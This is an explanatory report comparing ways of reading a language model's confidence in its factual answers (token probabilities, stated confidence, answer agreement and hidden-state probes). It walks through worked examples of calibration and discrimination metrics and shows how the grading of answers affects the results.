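# Proxies for a language model's factual self-assessment: which readout best tracks true accuracy?

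## What is a proxy for a language model's own judgement of its facts?

A proxy, in this report, is a number read from a language model or its output that stands in for the model's own judgement of whether an answer is true. Readers need one because a model's false sentences read much like its true ones, so the wording doesn't show which answers to trust. Researchers have tried the probability the model gave each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote the answer, the confidence level it states when asked, the agreement among its repeated answers, and measurements of the numbers inside its network.

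A proxy is a score that stands in for the model's own judgement, which nobody can look up. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of where in a model's computation such scores come from, that a model's uncertainty has no ground truth. Researchers can only check a score against something that does have one, and most papers use whether the answer was correct. Other choices lead to different conclusions about the same score.

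### From the question to the answer

For example, the right answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is Canberra. Sydney is a tempting wrong answer because it is bigger and more famous.

Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar layers. The model cuts the question into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, for each. The vectors then pass through the layers, and each layer does two things, which Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out for readers from philosophy. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the question mark can come to carry something about both "capital" and "Australia". A small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. Neither step overwrites what was there. As Ferrando,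 Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, both add to it:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. A 32-layer model reading an eight-token question computes 256 hidden states before it writes anything.

To predict the next token, the model uses only the hidden state of the last token at the last layer. It multiplies that vector by a large matrix, which gives one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose "Sydney" and "Canberra" are single tokens with logits of 6 and 5, and every other logit is much lower. Then "Sydney" gets a probability of about 73% and "Canberra" about 27%.

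A decoding method then chooses the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so here it gives "Sydney" every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it would give "Canberra" about once in four tries. The model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again for the next one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Long answers therefore have very low probabilities, so researchers usually average the log-probabilities over the tokens.

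Researchers take each proxy from some point along this route. A trained probe is a small classifier that reads a hidden state, either at the end of the question or on the word "Sydney". A distance score compares that hidden state with those of other questions or answers. Sequence probability comes from the softmax output for the tokens of "Sydney". Stated confidence is further text, such as "90%", that the model writes when asked how sure it is. To measure agreement, a researcher asks the question again ten or twenty times and checks how often the answers mean the same thing.

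Liang and colleagues arrange these reading points in order. The hidden state determines the token probabilities, which determine how likely each meaning is, so information can be lost at each step but not regained. The hidden state contains at least as much as the later points, but it may not make the best proxy, because a score can use only what someone has managed to extract, usually with the help of examples already marked right or wrong. Using repeated answers requires no such examples, but it takes many more runs of the model.

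### Four targets that are easy to confuse

If a model answers "Sydney" every time, even under sampling, a proxy could track at least four different facts about the situation.

A proxy can measure a model's judgement of whether a statement is true. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true regardless of what any model outputs, so a researcher can test a proxy on it without asking the model to answer a question. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) built such test statements from a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. For each true sentence, such as one saying Victor Hugo was born in France, they made a false version by replacing the object with another of the same kind, such as China.

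Whether the model's own answer is correct, by contrast, depends on the model and on how the answer was produced. In the softmax example above, the greedy answer is wrong, but about a quarter of the sampled answers are right. The correctness label therefore changes with the decoding method, even though the model and question are the same.

A proxy can also measure whether the model would give the same answer again, which can be entirely independent of whether the answer is true. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) sampled 30 responses to each question in a trivia dataset and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. In the "consistently incorrect" category, the same wrong answer appears at least half the time. The imaginary Sydney model belongs in a subtype of this category, where the right answer never appears. Such errors can also persist in conversation.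 *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) collected 81 trivia questions that the model Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after being asked once to answer again. Asking repeatedly, up to a fifth turn, corrected two of the answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. A proxy that perfectly measured repetition would give these errors high scores.

Researchers disagree about what "belief" should mean for a language model. On a purely behavioural reading, the Sydney model believes that Sydney is the capital, because its outputs settle the question. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes roughly this view, following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. It counts a model as believing something if, when asked directly, the model consistently outputs it or text that fits with it. This definition is easy to test, but it barely distinguishes believing a claim from repeating it.

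Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model instead, and ask more of anything they would call a belief. They want an internal representation that meets four conditions, each a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: what one decodes from the representation is mostly right on facts the model ought to have.
- Coherence: it treats "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is not the capital" as opposites, and doesn't change with rephrasing.
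- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation when it produces its output.

The conditions are included because a classifier can score highly on a dataset without having learned to detect truth. Any usable test set consists of settled facts, so its true statements are also easy to check online or believed by most Westerners, and the classifier may have learned one of those properties instead. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took a published probing method with over 80% accuracy on common facts and added negated sentences to the test. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing achieves on true-or-false statements.

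Belief in this internal sense can also be false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studies models with false facts implanted in them. After some of the implanting methods, probes for truth classified the false statement as true and the original fact as false. If a model were made to believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that tracked its belief faithfully would classify that false statement as true. A model may also have no belief about a statement. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a statement true for a model only if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, and adds a third label, "neither", which a two-way classifier cannot give.

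A more modest option is to drop belief and define knowledge relative to a score. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible incorrect one, and count how often the score puts the correct answer higher:

knowledge = pairs ranked correctly ÷ all pairs

If the candidate answers are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, and Canberra is correct, a model whose sequence probabilities rank them Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne has placed the correct answer above one of the two wrong ones. Its knowledge measured by sequence probability is therefore 0.5. If a probe on the same model's hidden states ranks Canberra first, its knowledge measured by the probe is 1.

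This gap occurs in practice. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in its sampled answers. They call this hidden knowledge. A sceptic can accept the 9% figure but dispute the term "knowledge", because the probe learned to rank answers from labelled examples and their definition doesn't require the model itself to use the ranking.

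### Judging an answer and judging a question

Two quantities, P(True) and P(I know), recur throughout this literature. Both come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic.

To measure P(True), the researcher shows the model the question, the proposed answer "Sydney", and the options true and false, then reads the probability the model puts on true. Kadavath and colleagues call this a question about the world, because the answer's validity is an external fact even if the model wrote the answer. The model also has no explicit way to tell its own words from someone else's.

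P(I know) estimates, from the question alone, the chance that the model will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues regard this as a question about the model, since different models know different things. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share that were correct as the target. If 20 were correct, the training data held 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then added a small extra output to the model and trained the model to predict the label from the last token of the question.

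A high P(I know) doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues give an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about three times in four by picking numbers at random. They also concede that the trained output might reflect how hard a question is in general, and so might carry little information about this model in particular.

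Mahaut and colleagues use both names more broadly. They use P(True) for any estimate of whether a stated fact is true, and P(I know) for any estimate of whether the model can answer a question. Most methods can be adapted to supply either, but agreement among repeated answers cannot score a finished statement, because the model must generate those answers. Sequence probability has no answer to score before the model responds, so Mahaut and colleagues averaged it over the question's tokens, which measures how surprising the question is. Orgad, Gekhman and Tran all use P(True) only for the prompted version.

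Probes can also be applied before or after the answer. A probe at the end of the question gives one score per question, before any answer exists, so it cannot distinguish a sampled "Canberra" from a sampled "Sydney". Orgad and colleagues trained probes at every position and found a strong signal right after the question, which weakened as the model wrote and then peaked on the exact words of the answer. They interpreted the early signal as information about the model's general ability to answer the question.

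### Five families of proxy

The table sorts the proxies by what a user needs in order to compute them. A run here means one generated answer or one extra prompt.

| Family | What it reads when the answer is "Sydney" | Access needed | Labelled examples | Runs per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | Probability of the tokens in "Sydney", or of "true" when asked about "Sydney" | Token probabilities | None | One, plus one for P(True) |
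| Stated confidence | A level such as "90%" in the model's text | Text only | None | One or two |
| Repeated answers | How far the answers agree in meaning | Text only | None | Often 10 to 20, plus a way to compare meanings |
| Trained probe | A hidden state from the question or the answer | Hidden states | Hundreds to tens of thousands | One |
| Hidden-space distance | How near a hidden state lies to the average of known cases | Hidden states | Usually some, to form the averages | One |

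P(True) doesn't fit perfectly in the top row. Mahaut and colleagues treat it as a hybrid because it prompts for a verdict, as stated confidence does, but reads a probability instead of the text. P(I know) looks similar but has quite different requirements. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), which compares confidence methods on models that take both images and text, lists P(True) as needing token scores but no training, and P(I know) as needing hidden states and training.

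Reading a model's hidden states requires access to its weights, so most studies of probes and distances use open-weight models, which are generally far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. Liang and colleagues count 41 methods that read hidden states. Of these, 34 estimate a property of the model's output, most often by fitting a classifier to correctness labels, and what the resulting score measures depends heavily on what those labels recorded.

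### Why "self-assessment" is an interpretation

Any of these scores could predict a model's accuracy without reflecting the model's assessment of itself. Someone who knows that people often mistake Sydney for Australia's capital could predict the model's error without access to the model, and a proxy might succeed in the same way. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that confidence can correlate with accuracy through evidence about the question alone, without any monitoring of one's own state. Researchers disagree about whether probes detect anything beyond such evidence. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites work in which simple readings of hidden states predict whether a model will recall a fact, and other work that traces much of this success to superficial patterns in the questions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses truth probes but acknowledges that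 they may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixed results on whether models have access to their own states that an outside observer lacks. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Tran found that stated confidence, sequence probability, P(True) and a probe moved in different directions over the same conversations, so they cannot all measure a single inner confidence.

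## How is a proxy scored against true accuracy?

To score a proxy, researchers collect a model's answers, mark each one right or wrong, and compare the marks with the proxy's numbers. They may measure discrimination or calibration. A proxy discriminates well if right answers get higher numbers than wrong ones. It is well calibrated if its numbers work as probabilities, so that about 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are right. A proxy can have either quality without the other, so two papers can rank the same proxies differently and both be correct.

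### Two proxies on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Proxy A gives every answer 0.6. Proxy B gives 0.95 to five answers, all of them right, and 0.05 to the other five, of which one is right.

AUROC measures discrimination. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, define it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer looks less uncertain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. Under Proxy B, the right answer scores higher in 20 pairs and ties in four. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 22/24, or 0.917. Under Proxy A, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing them all by ten would not change it. It therefore suits proxies such as sequence probability, which aren't read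 directly as the chance of being right.

The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) also measures discrimination. If a user accepts every answer above some cutoff, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that are accepted. With Proxy B, a cutoff of 0.9 gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 5/6. To get the last right answer, the user has to accept everything, and precision falls to 0.6. The area is therefore 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 0.6 = 0.933. Proxy A gets 0.6, the share of right answers, which is the chance level. That level changes with the data and with what the user is looking for. For finding errors, Proxy B's area is 0.8 and Proxy A's is 0.4. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-test of methods for detecting false answers, reports PR-AUC alongside AUROC because PR-AUC is more useful when right and wrong answers are far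 from equally common.

Expected calibration error (ECE) divides the scores into bins, takes the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Proxy A has one occupied bin with no gap, so its ECE is 0. Proxy B has gaps of 0.05 and 0.15, so its ECE is 0.10. ECE does not measure how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so Proxy A counts as perfectly calibrated even though it is useless for deciding which answers to trust.

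The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the proxy's score and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. Proxy A gets (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.24, and Proxy B gets 0.0925.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Murphy decomposition, which comes from weather forecasting, splits a Brier score into components. It groups answers that have the same proxy score. For group k, pₖ is that proxy score, qₖ is the share of answers that are right, and wₖ is the group's share of all answers. The share of all answers that are right is q̄.

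*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. The average squared error within a group is

qₖ(pₖ − 1)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = pₖ² − 2pₖqₖ + qₖ

Adding and subtracting qₖ² turns this into (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). The first part is the cost of giving the wrong number. The second would remain even with the right number, because the group mixes right and wrong answers. Averaging over the groups and rewriting the second part in terms of q̄ gives

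Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − q̄)² + q̄(1 − q̄)

or, in words, Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' true accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers were right, so no proxy can change it.

| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
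|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.917 |
| PR-AUC (right answers) | 0.6 | 0.933 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0125 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier | 0.24 | 0.0925 |

Forecasters have long known about Proxy A. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that always forecasting the long-run frequency of rain is reliable, though few people would call it informative. Bröcker also proves that a forecast that can be computed from another cannot have higher resolution than the original. Rounding a score to five verbal labels may therefore lose resolution but cannot add any.

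Resolution ignores whether scores rise or fall with accuracy. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a score that is 0 for everything true and 1 for everything false. Its resolution is the highest possible, but its reliability term is 1, the worst possible, and its AUROC would be 0. ECE depends on the number and placement of the bin edges, so *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a different calibration statistic instead. Binning also affects the decomposition, which is exact only if all the scores in a bin are equal.

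### Three proxies on 842 questions

Real proxies can behave rather like Proxy A. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared stated confidence, a probe and agreement among ten sampled answers. They used five open-weight Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, four tuned to follow instructions and one untuned "base" model. The six task tiers were questions about popular entities, questions about obscure ones, SimpleQA's deliberately hard factual questions, grade-school arithmetic problems, and easier and harder competition mathematics. Each pairing of a model with a tier formed a cell, giving 30 cells of 500 questions each. They pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for passing them before they saw the results.

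The probe read the last token of the prompt, before any answer existed, and learned to predict whether the ten answers would disagree in meaning. It was not trained on correctness, so its results here don't show how well a correctness probe would do.

All three proxies were available for 842 test questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly.

| Proxy | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
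|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Answer agreement | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE of the three proxies and agreement has the worst, though stated confidence's lead over the probe nearly disappears with ten bins instead of fifteen. The order is reversed for Brier score, because agreement has twice the resolution of stated confidence, which far outweighs agreement's poorer calibration. Giving every answer a score of 0.28 would produce a Brier score of about 0.202. Stated confidence improves on that by 0.031 and agreement by 0.056.

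Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low ECE to clustering. After calibration within each cell, stated confidence stayed close to the average accuracy, as Proxy A does, and never rose above 0.5 in nine of the ten cells that supplied the 842 questions. Without such rescaling, stated confidence can be very badly calibrated. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the raw confidence of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B and found an ECE of 0.178 on the trivia dataset TriviaQA and 0.661 on SimpleQA, where the model was right only 7% of the time. Their probe, trained on correctness, had an ECE of 0.015 on TriviaQA and 0.075 on SimpleQA.

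The resolution figures also depend on how much the ten cells differ in difficulty. A proxy that gave every question its cell's average accuracy would show some resolution. Ghosh and colleagues report that the correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.086 before calibration to 0.83 afterwards, mostly because of differences in difficulty between cells. The twofold advantage of agreement was therefore measured on this mixture of tasks and may be larger or smaller within any one of them.

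A more basic problem with stated confidence was that it changed with the wording of the request. One prompt asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. Another offered five labels from "certain" to "no idea". A third let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. If these prompts measured one underlying confidence, they should rank the questions in a similar order, and the pre-registered requirement was a rank correlation of at least 0.60. The correlations were 0.126 between the number and the labels, 0.247 between the labels and the choice to pass, and −0.069 between the number and the choice to pass. Of the 15,000 numeric replies, 13,121 were 90 or more. Under the scoring rule, answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which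 they had given at least 90.

One of the five hypotheses required the wordings to agree, and it failed. A second predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated proxy, followed by the probe and then stated confidence. It also failed: the three proxies' ECEs on the full test set ranged from 0.036 to 0.043, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. A third held that disagreements between stated confidence and the other proxies would fall into distinct types tied to features of the question, but the pattern did not repeat across cells. A planned comparison of base and tuned models was impossible because the base model used only two of the five labels.

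The remaining hypothesis got partial support. It predicted that the probe would start to work at an earlier layer for factual questions than for reasoning, and it passed the planned test only narrowly. In a finer follow-up, which the researchers designed after seeing those results, the probe started to work on average 7% of the way through the network for factual questions and 28% for reasoning. The hypothesis also predicted an earlier start in larger models, but this did not happen. In nine of the eleven factual cells, the probe at its starting layer did no better than a classifier that used only the words of the question, so the early signal may simply reflect the type of question.

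This study is fairly small, with one model family and 100 test questions per cell. But its grading seems sound, because a human check matched the automatic marks on 195 of 200 outputs, and all five mismatches were correct mathematical answers in an unexpected format.

### How the answers get their marks

All the metrics assume that the model's answers have been graded correctly, but not every study checks its grading. Datasets usually come with a short reference answer to each question, and a program compares the model's answer with it. For years the usual tool was ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure originally designed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, then combines the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this sequence covers into one score.

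Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney". The only shared word is "Canberra", which is all of the reference but only an eighth of the answer, so the ROUGE-L score is 0.22. With a common cutoff of 0.3, the program marks this correct answer wrong. It would also accept "Lake Tanganyika" when the reference is "Lake Victoria", since half the words match.

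*The Illusion of Progress* scored six proxies on two open-weight models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, once using ROUGE-L to grade the models' answers and once using a language model as judge. For the Mistral model on questions that people had typed into Google, the AUROC of perplexity, a length-averaged form of sequence probability, fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L to 0.584 with the judge. Semantic entropy, a measure of how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings, fell from 0.836 to 0.729 but rose from fourth place to first. Three human annotators then graded 200 answers. Agreement with the annotators was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L, but the sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two graders differed, so ROUGE-L would do better on ordinary answers.

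Bad marks don't have to change a ranking. If a grader flips marks at random with probability p, on a set with as many right answers as wrong ones, then

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

as Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show. With 10% of marks flipped, a proxy at 0.80 drops to 0.74 and one at 0.70 drops to 0.66. Both look worse, and the order stays the same.

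A bias shared by the grader and the proxy distorts the ranking, and Santilli and colleagues identify answer length as the main source. Longer answers tend to have lower ROUGE-L scores and lower total probabilities. A long correct answer can therefore get a low proxy score and also be graded wrong, which counts in the proxy's favor. Across four models and four datasets, an answer's token count was competitive with real proxies under most word-overlap grading but ranked last under language-model judges. *The Illusion of Progress* shows the effect of length by repeating the content of the Mistral answers four times, which added no information but raised an AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

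The link between length and error is only partly a grading artefact, however. When the judge marked the answers in *The Illusion of Progress*, Mistral's wrong answers were still longer on average, and the average length of repeated answers reached an AUROC of 0.713, close to the 0.732 of semantic entropy.

Language-model judges agree with people more closely than word-overlap scores do, but their verdicts depend on the grading criterion in the prompt. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two criteria. A judge of faithfulness rejects any claim that the reference doesn't support, while a judge of factual correctness rejects only claims that contradict the reference or are false. The criteria conflict when a model gives the right answer and adds a true detail that isn't in the reference, such as the year Canberra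 became Australia's capital.

A person marked 900 answers for factual correctness, and these marks were compared with those of seven judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the 300 answers from a Mistral model, GPT-5.4 with a faithfulness prompt had a kappa of 0.021. It wrongly rejected 144 answers and wrongly accepted none. With a prompt about factual correctness, its kappa was 0.619. The same change of prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's kappa only from 0.693 to 0.706, so a more capable judge will not necessarily apply the intended criterion. Two people marking the same answers had a kappa of 0.808.

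Word overlap had the opposite fault in this study. When Valjakka and colleagues fitted the ROUGE-L cutoff to the human marks, the cutoff dropped to between 0.03 and 0.07, and ROUGE-L's mistakes were then mostly wrong answers marked as correct. Whether ROUGE-L is too lenient or too strict depends on the cutoff, and the best cutoff depends on how wordy the model is.

Researchers who can choose how answers are graded can make a favourite method look better than it is, even by accident. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the most favourable grader for each of 14 proxies. The log-probability of an answer's least likely token ranked among the top three proxies in 12.5% of tests under their reference grading, and in 50% under the grader that favoured it most. They recommend computing the AUROC separately under several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved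 the random variation in the estimate.

### One response or a success rate

Even when every answer is marked correctly, a proxy can be scored on how well it predicts either the mark for one sampled answer or the model's success rate over many. For the earlier model that answers "Canberra" 27% of the time and "Sydney" otherwise, a single mark is 1 or 0, while the average over many samples is about 0.27. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "response calibration" for how well a score matches the single mark and "capability calibration" for how well it matches the success rate. The ideal response score here is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney", while the ideal capability score is 0.27 whichever answer the model gives.

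For a score that depends only on the question, they prove a simple relation between the two Brier scores:

capability Brier = expected response Brier − average variance of correctness

In the Canberra example, the model's true accuracy is 0.27, so the variance is 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.197. A score of 0.5 has an expected response Brier of 0.25. Subtracting the variance leaves a capability Brier of 0.053, which is (0.5 − 0.27)². A score of 0.27 has a capability Brier of 0 but still has an expected response Brier of 0.197. Grading one answer per question therefore penalizes a good question-level proxy for the model's randomness.

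The difference between a success rate and the mark on a single answer matters when a user plans to sample repeatedly. With a success rate of 0.27, the chance that at least one of four answers is right is 1 − 0.73⁴, or 72%. A prediction based on one answer's mark would be either 0% or 100%. Yang and colleagues estimated success rates from 100 answers per question and predicted the chance of at least one success in 64 tries on 500 mathematics problems. For Qwen3-8B, the average squared error was 0.154 when they used the true mark of one response and 0.013 when they used a probe trained on success rates.

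The proxy that best matched the success rate varied with the model. On TriviaQA, the capability Brier score of Olmo-3-7B was 0.272 for stated confidence and 0.110 for a probe. For the larger gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.120 and 0.103, but after the researchers rescaled stated confidence on labelled examples, its score improved to 0.081, better than the probe's.

When a test set holds several answers to each question, a proxy can get a high AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones, even if it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. Xi and colleagues checked for this by comparing only answers to the same question. Their probe's AUROC was then 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, and on every dataset it was 0.07 to 0.24 below the overall AUROC. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as taking a majority vote.

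## What do token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated answers measure?

Token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated answers can all track accuracy without access to hidden states, but each also depends on other things, such as the wording of the answer, the wording of the request and the model's training.

### Token probabilities

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to the three tokens in its answer. Researchers turn these into one score in several ways.

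| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, not averaged | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.216 |
| Mean log-probability | (ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.3) ÷ 3 | −0.51 |
| Geometric mean | e^(−0.51) | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 1 ÷ 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Minimum token log-probability | ln 0.3 | −1.20 (a probability of 0.3) |

The mean log-probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities and perplexity rank answers in the same order (reversed for perplexity), so they have the same AUROC. The minimum token probability can rank answers differently because it depends only on the least likely token.

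Token entropy uses the whole distribution from which the model drew a token:

token entropy = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) distinguishes entropy, which is high when many continuations were plausible, from perplexity, which is high when the chosen token was surprising. In the earlier example, where "Sydney" had a probability of 73% and "Canberra" 27%, the entropy is 0.58 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) whichever city the model writes, but the perplexity is higher if it writes "Canberra", because that token was less probable.

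Averaging over tokens removes the penalty on long answers, but it lets easy tokens raise the score. Suppose the model puts seven easy tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, in front of the three above, as in "The capital of Australia is". The geometric mean rises from 0.60 to 0.85, although the model's confidence in the fact hasn't changed. The minimum stays at 0.3, but in another answer the least likely token might be a comma or part of an unusual phrase. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that averaging has little theoretical justification. It assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, but on trivia questions long answers are often more uncertain.

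Sequence probability also depends on wording. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, "It's Canberra" 0.4 and "Sydney" 0.1, it will name the right city nine times in ten, but neither correct string has a probability above 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem in their multiple-choice tests by labelling the options with letters, so that each answer was a single token with no paraphrases, which isn't possible with open questions.

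### Asking the model about its answer

P(True) turns an open question into a choice between two letters. Kadavath and colleagues labelled the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the score is the probability of A as a share of the two:

P(True) = p(A) ÷ (p(A) + p(B))

If the model puts a probability of 0.6 on A, 0.2 on B and the rest on other tokens, P(True) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses the same formula with "yes" and "no".

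P(True) depends less on the wording of the answer but more on the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues found that without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so the examples seem to have taught the model how to use the scale more than how to tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on short-answer tasks. Models of every size were also better at judging answers from smaller models than their own, possibly because a model's own mistakes are answers it already treated as plausible.

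Prompts can ask for stated confidence in many formats. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a number with two decimal places, a digit from 0 to 9, and a choice of low, medium or high. Researchers convert verbal levels to numbers by a fixed rule, such as spacing seven levels evenly from 0 to 1. The choice of format can change which answers get high scores, as the mismatch between prompts in the previous section showed.

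What stated confidence measures also depends on when the model states it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before reasoning can reflect only the question, which makes it a kind of P(I know), while confidence stated afterwards can also reflect the reasoning and the answer.

A model generates its stated confidence as text, so the number may follow habits learned in training. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) lists the phrasing of the prompt and the fluency of the preceding reasoning as other possible influences. Small models often give nearly the same number every time. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 stated the maximum confidence for 97.7% of answers, although only 57% were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, close to chance. Token entropy from a single run of the same model reached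 0.701, so the output probabilities contained information that the stated numbers lacked.

Making a model compare answers can produce more varied confidence numbers. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 methods that use only text, on four models and three sets of open questions. Asking for one answer and one confidence number gave an average AUROC of 0.722 and an ECE of 0.235. Asking for several candidate answers plus "none of the above", with confidences adding up to 1, gave an AUROC of 0.771 and an ECE of 0.141.

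### Agreement among repeated answers

Self-consistency is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. If seven of ten answers are "Canberra" and three are "Sydney", self-consistency is 0.7.

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to measure uncertainty about an answer's meaning, regardless of its wording. They sampled several answers, grouped those that meant the same thing, and computed entropy over the groups. A much smaller model, trained to recognise implication, placed two answers in the same group if each implied the other in the context of the question. When the researchers checked 300 answers by hand, this test was right 92.7% of the time on trivia and 95.5% on questions about a passage.

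In the original version of semantic entropy, the probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of the strings that express it. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Canberra" 0.4 and "Sydney" 0.1, the entropy over strings is 0.94 nats. Merging the first two strings gives two meanings with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

When token probabilities are unavailable, researchers can count answers instead, as *HalluScan* (2026) does:

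semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ = samples with meaning k ÷ all samples

For the seven-to-three split, this gives −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61 nats. Semantic entropy is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning and 2.30 if each has a different meaning. Unlike self-consistency, it also depends on how the minority answers are distributed. If two of the three minority answers are Sydney and one is Melbourne, self-consistency is still 0.7 but semantic entropy rises to 0.80.

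Both formulas measure how consistently the model gives the same answer, so seven answers of "Sydney" and three of "Canberra" get the same scores as three of "Sydney" and seven of "Canberra". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024, *Nature*) therefore presented semantic entropy as a detector of confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, rather than of every false answer.

Semantic entropy also gives one score per question, regardless of which answer the model wrote. This makes it better suited to what Yang and colleagues call capability calibration than to what they call response calibration.

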